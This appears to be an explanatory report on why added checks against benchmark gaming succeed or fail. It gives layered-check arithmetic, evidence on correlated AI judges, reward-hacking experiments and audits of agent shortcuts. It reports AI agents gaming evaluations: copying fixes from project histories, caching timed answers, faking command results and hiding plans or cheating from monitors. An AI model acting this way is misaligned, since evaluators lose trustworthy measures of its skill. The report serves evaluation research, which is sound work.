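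Most software isn't written in a proof assistant, so a proof about it often covers a simplified model of the code. Amazon's cloud business uses such a model for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, Amazon's engineers prove security properties of a model written in Lean, then run the model and the production code on the same inputs and compare the results. The proof covers every input to the model, but the production code could still behave differently on inputs the engineers didn't try.

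A program written and proved correct in Lean can still fail because of code the proofs don't cover. *Who Watches the Watchers* (kirancodes.me, 2026) describes two bugs found by automated testing of lean-zip, a program for ZIP files. The first was in a part of the program that had no specification, and a crafted file could trigger it and crash the program. The second was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs had assumed to be correct, and a 156-byte file could trigger it.

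## When added checks work: the cases compared

A developer can train a model against Lean's kernel for months and still get real proofs. Few of the other checks in the eight cases would stay reliable under that kind of training. Evaluators learned something important from most of them, but the checks became easier to beat, or would have, once somebody had a reason to try.

| Case | Measure | Who or what optimised it | Added check | What it revealed | How the check was or could be gamed |
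|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School tests | Scores on the official test | Teachers and schools | A different test that didn't count | Much of the rise did not carry over | Preparing for the second test once it counts |
| Medical training posts | Number of publications | Applicants | Confirming that papers exist | Some applicants had misrepresented articles | Listing slight but genuine papers, or buying authorship |
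| SWE-bench | Bug fixes that pass automatic tests | AI developers and their models | Review by programmers | Faulty tests, memorised fixes, code that maintainers would reject | Writing code that looks tidy to the reviewer |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors' votes | AI developers | Fresh votes and a correction for style | Lucky or customised entries, a preference for long answers | Flattery and other habits that the correction leaves out |
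| Hidden questions | Scores on a familiar test | Developers and automatic searches | New or held-out questions | Some models and programs did much worse | Learning from repeated scores, or guessing the hidden conditions |
| AI agents in tests | Tasks completed | The agents | Monitors and transcript review | Every model in one set of tests tried to cheat | Faking command results, or leaving plans out of written reasoning |
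| Training against a check | Reward from a learned score or monitor | The training process | A second score or monitor, kept out of training | Quality can fall while the reward rises | Retraining until the second one is quiet too |
| Computer-checked proofs | Proofs the kernel accepts | Mathematicians and AI models | Other checkers, and a review of the statement | The Riemann proof is genuine | A false proof that exploited bugs in two checkers |

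In several cases, the check changed how people gamed the measure but did not stop the gaming. For example, residency applicants who stop inventing papers can still pad their publication lists with minor papers.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose an evaluator has three checks, and each misses 10% of shortcuts. If their errors are independent, a shortcut gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three miss the same shortcuts, the second and third add nothing, and 10% still get through.

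Even a 0.1% chance of a shortcut passing matters when a system can try many times. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one shortcut passes is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With the shared blind spot, the chance exceeds 99% after 50 attempts.

Checks also reject some honest work. If each of the three checks passes 95% of honest submissions and their errors are independent, about 86% (0.95³) will pass all three. The table starts with 1,000 submissions, 900 that are honest and 100 that use shortcuts.

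| Number of checks | Honest work accepted | Shortcuts accepted if errors are independent | Shortcuts accepted if checks share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 855 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 812 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 772 | 0.1 | 10 |

Even if the checks' errors are independent, the third check rejects about 41 honest submissions and catches an average of 0.9 shortcuts. That could be worthwhile if one false success would lead somebody to release a dangerous model, but it is hardly worthwhile for a leaderboard. If the checks share a blind spot, the second and third together can reject 83 honest submissions without catching any shortcuts.

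Added checks work best when each guards against a different problem. In *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026), agents have two hours to make a language model run faster on one graphics chip. The easiest way is to damage the model, so one check requires the model to keep at least 95% of its original accuracy on 500 questions. An AI judge searches the files and logs for other tricks, such as swapping in a smaller model. The final speed test uses requests that the agent hasn't seen. Of 180 runs, 117 passed both the accuracy check and the judge. Another 34 failed or didn't complete the accuracy check, the judge flagged 11, and 18 had server failures.

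People audited 50 of the runs and found that the judge had wrongly flagged none and had missed one violation. Its miss rate depends on how many of those 50 runs contained a violation. If only five did, it missed 20% of violations, not 2%.

### How independent AI judges are

Evaluators often hope to get independent errors by asking several AI models to judge the same work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

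effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. The first five judges supply 1.96 of that, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models on the panel were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent errors. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel on this set and 6.5 percentage points better on a second set.

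Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But when Kohli accounted for difficulty, it explained little of the shortfall, and on a different task, choosing the better of two answers, the panel was worth only about two votes.

It isn't clear how to choose judges that make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among models from the same developer and among more accurate models, so picking better judges can make a panel less independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, and neither model family nor the style of the instructions offered a simple explanation for which errors they shared. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had more similar errors than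 the average pair of different models, but the correlation was still below 0.4.

### What optimisation does to independence

The 0.1% figure assumes that shortcuts arrive at random. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of shortcut and each of the three checks independently misses 100 of them. On average, all three will miss the same one kind. A system that tries kinds at random will then get past the checks about once in 1,000 attempts. But a system that repeats whatever earned a reward has to find that kind only once, and from then on it passes all three checks every time.

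Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out a version of this for judges who give scores. Part of each judge's error is its own and part is common to the panel. Averaging cancels the first part and leaves the second:

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Here J is the number of judges, σ is the typical size of one judge's error and ρ is the average correlation between judges' errors. If a model writes K answers and the panel picks the one it scores highest, the panel's score for that answer will on average be too high by at most √(2 × variance × ln K). This assumes that the errors are normally distributed, and it leaves out any error that is the same for every answer.

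With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.25, the limit is 1.74 when four judges choose among 32 answers and 1.43 when sixteen do. But if the model writes 1,000 answers, the limit for sixteen judges rises to 2.03, which is worse than for four judges with 32 answers. The model can produce more answers far more easily than an evaluator can find judges with new kinds of error.

Comparing judges' scores can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge rates a confident but wrong answer 2 points too high, the scores look the same as they would if the answer were 2 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that finding the error requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions. Agreement among the judges therefore doesn't rule out a shared error, and disagreement can be harmless if their errors cancel.

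Panels still help somewhat. On school maths problems, Afrin and Shihab found that panels of five judges overrated the chosen answer less than single judges did, and picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often. None of the more complex ways of combining the scores clearly picked better answers than a plain average. The test was weak because the model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) similarly found in *Helping or Herding?* that groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not end it, because all the members made similar mistakes. Groups whose members had separate pretraining, the long first stage of training, did better than groups whose members differed only in the final stage.

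Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a panel of evaluator models under stronger pressure. They trained a small model on GSM8K's maths problems and rewarded it when an evaluator rated its answer correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed with further training while the reward kept rising. The model filled its solutions with empty assurances that the answer was right. Averaging four evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

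Telling a single evaluator the true answer to 1% of the problems largely prevented it. In this experiment, that helped much more than three extra opinions did. But the answers were numbers that somebody had already worked out, and for many tasks, getting true answers to even 1% of the problems would be expensive.

### Five conditions for a check that lasts

The cases suggest that an added check is most likely to keep working when:

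- it observes something different from the first measure;
- nobody can predict its content;
- it gives little feedback;
- nobody trains on it;
- passing it by a shortcut costs more than having the skill.

Chicago's retest added too little new information because it used another version of the same exam, which could reveal altered answer sheets but not coaching. Collecting new votes on Chatbot Arena has the same weakness, since voters still prefer long answers. Even a check that measures something different can miss the skill. For example, confirming that an applicant's paper exists doesn't help predict whether the applicant will be a good doctor.

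Secret content can still be predictable. The agents in the Hugging Face incident calculated flags they had never seen. Secrets can also leak. NIST reports that CAISI accidentally left the flag for one hacking puzzle in a configuration file, where agents found it.

Each round of feedback reveals a little of what a check contains, even to a contest entrant who submits random answers. A verdict meant to discourage a method can also spread it. In Vaid's experiments, for example, agents copied cheats that had been rejected.

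Training on a check applies the same pressure much more strongly, and it can teach a model to hide its cheating from a monitor. But the result depends on what the check rewards. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, for example, the true answers were part of the training and still helped.

Lean's kernel breaks three of these conditions. Its rules are public, it gives a verdict on every attempt, and developers can train models against it. It still works because, apart from bugs, it accepts only valid proofs. Evaluators need to keep a check secret, withhold its verdicts and keep it out of training when the check is incomplete, meaning that some wrong answers can pass it. A complete check doesn't need these protections, but nobody can write one for most skills.

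The most important condition is how much effort a shortcut takes compared with learning the skill, since the other conditions help largely by making shortcuts harder. In a practical stitching exam, no trick is easier than learning to stitch. A publication count is easier to game, because a case report written in a weekend adds as much to it as a serious study. When a task has no honest solution, no amount of skill can earn the score, so even a very laborious shortcut is the easiest way to succeed. This helps explain why agents facing such tasks went to so much trouble at Hugging Face.

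Reusing a shortcut also reduces the effort it takes per task. One that takes a thousand hours to discover averages one hour per task if it works on a thousand tasks. Finding a bug in Lean's kernel takes a great deal of skill, but afterwards anyone can copy the false proof until the developers fix the bug.

### Auditing whether a score required the skill

An evaluator can also look for shortcuts in the records of tests that agents have already taken. In July 2026, Shao and colleagues developed a method that traces three steps: the test exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the resulting score misleads. An AI judge looks for evidence of each step in the task description, the agent's actions, the submitted work and the grader's output. A program then checks that the cited evidence exists.

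Two tasks from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, show why the steps need separate evidence. In one, the agent had to search for a very short fixed sequence of comparisons that would sort any 16 numbers. The task description mentioned a known solution with 60 comparisons, and the agent submitted it with no sign of having searched and received full marks. In the other, the agent had to write a fast program to combine two tables of data. It could read a file containing the expected results, but it never used them and wrote a real program. The second test needs repair as much as the first, but there is no reason to doubt the agent's score on it.

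Shao and colleagues measure the damage by the gap G, the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it.

In one constructed example, a program had to work out which variables in a dataset caused which others. The data always listed causes before their effects. A method that relied on this order scored 0.639 with it and 0.018 without it, a gap (G) of 0.621. Across five cases, the gap ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. These gaps are very large on a scale from 0 to 1, but they come from the few cases with a usable comparison, so they don't show how large the gap is on the average benchmark.

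The smallest gap is also the least certain. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems from OpenAI, runs that closely matched the paper behind a problem averaged 0.850, and the others averaged 0.403. This compares different runs rather than the same runs with and without the paper, and an agent persistent enough to find the paper might have scored higher than the others even without it.

The full audit covered 2,385 records from 15 benchmarks:

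| Records | Number audited | Number with a finding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 | 67.0% |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, suspicious runs only | 106 | 23 | 21.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro, suspicious runs only | 130 | 14 | 10.8% |
| All others | 1,619 | 39 | 2.4% |

The two high figures mean different things. In most of the Frontier Science findings, the agent had located the source paper and copied its answer. The team audited only successful runs there, so the 331 findings are 67% of the successes but 34% of all 960 attempts. AutoLab's 24 are tasks where a shortcut was available, and the agent did the work honestly in several of them. Some of the records in the last row also came from runs the team had flagged as suspicious.

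The AI judge makes mistakes too. On 53 human-labelled Frontier Science runs, it caught 29 of the 38 that had copied from a source and wrongly flagged 2 others. If its error rates were the same on all 494, the true share of misleading successes would be over 80%, though 53 runs are too few for a precise correction. The judge also receives only the evidence selected by an earlier filter, unless it requests more. The default judge, GPT-5.5, was one of the two models whose Frontier Science runs the team audited, so it may have overlooked tricks that it would use itself.

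The hardest shortcuts to spot look like good programming. One speed test let a program warm up on the same inputs it was later timed on. An agent stored the answers during the warm-up and looked them up in 0.009 milliseconds during the test. Programmers often store results like this, so only someone who knew how the timing worked would see a problem.

### Tracing one SWE-bench Pro score

OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro looked for faulty tasks, but a score can also be misleading when a task's tests are sound. In one run that Shao and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.8 had to add a way of importing book records to the OpenLibrary project. The solution was exposed because the task's ID included the code that identifies the original developers' change, and the project's history is public. The model downloaded the history, found the change and copied the finished files. The tests passed, so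 the copied work counted towards the model's score for programming skill.

The gap for this run is unknown because nobody repeated it without the shortcut. If the model would pass 4 times in 10 with the network switched off, the gap would be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If it would pass every time, the gap would be zero, even though it copied in this run. The record proves that the score didn't require the skill, but it doesn't prove that the model lacked the skill.

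Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Rewriting the vague instructions and unfair tests that OpenAI found would not prevent this copying. Reviewing tasks and reviewing runs find different faults, so doing both helps a lot in this case.

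The evidence is less complete for the memorised fixes in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI found that models had seen the fixes and showed some signs of using them, but the effect on scores would be hard to measure, because evaluators can't easily remove what a model has memorised the way they can switch off network access.

### Whether more layers are worth having

Human checking takes a lot of work. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI needed 1,430 reviews by engineers, five for each suspicious task. AISI says that checking for cheating delays its results, and warns that pressure to keep up with new models may leave outside evaluators too little time to do it well. Extra checks can also create false confidence. For example, a reader may mistake agreement among nine judges for near certainty.

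A more serious objection is that checking can make cheating worse. When evaluators punish the cheating they detect, only the kind they can't see remains. A new check can also become a target, as the grader did for the agents at Hugging Face. Money can deal with the cost of checks, and better statistics can deal with the false confidence, but a report that finds less cheating may only mean, as METR warned, that the models have become better at hiding it.

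Some fixes, however, remove a particular shortcut. A grader that restores the original tests before running them doesn't have to detect a model's edits, so the model gains nothing by learning to hide them. Withholding the project's history would likewise protect SWE-bench Pro better than a monitor that looks for copying.

Reuse of a shortcut also makes it easier for evaluators to catch. Suppose they examine a random 5% of successful attempts closely enough to recognise a shortcut. They will probably miss one used in a single attempt, but they have only a 0.6% chance of missing one used in 100. Once they find it, a single repair can close it everywhere. Such audits are becoming cheaper because AI models can now inspect tests and transcripts in a depth that OpenAI says was impractical until recently. They work less well against shortcuts that leave no trace in the record, such as a remembered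 answer.

Another layer of checking is therefore most worth adding when it covers something the existing layers don't and the evaluator will use its findings to repair the task. If the evaluator will only penalise the model, the money is probably better spent on a few independently verified answers.
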